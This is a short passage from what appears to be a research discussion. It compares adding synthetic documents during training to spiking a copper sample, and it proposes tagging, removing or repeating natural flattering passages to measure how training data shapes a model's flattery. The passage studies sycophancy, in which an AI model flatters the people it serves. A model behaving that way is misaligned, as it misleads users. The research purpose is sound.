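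The calculation works for copper because the added copper is the same as the copper in the sample. Synthetic documents differ from natural text in content, the model often sees them at a different point in training, and their effects may not be proportional to the dose. Researchers could make the comparison fairer by removing or repeating natural flattering passages at random points in training. They would need a tagger to find those passages, and people to label a sample of the text it didn't flag to estimate how much flattery remained.
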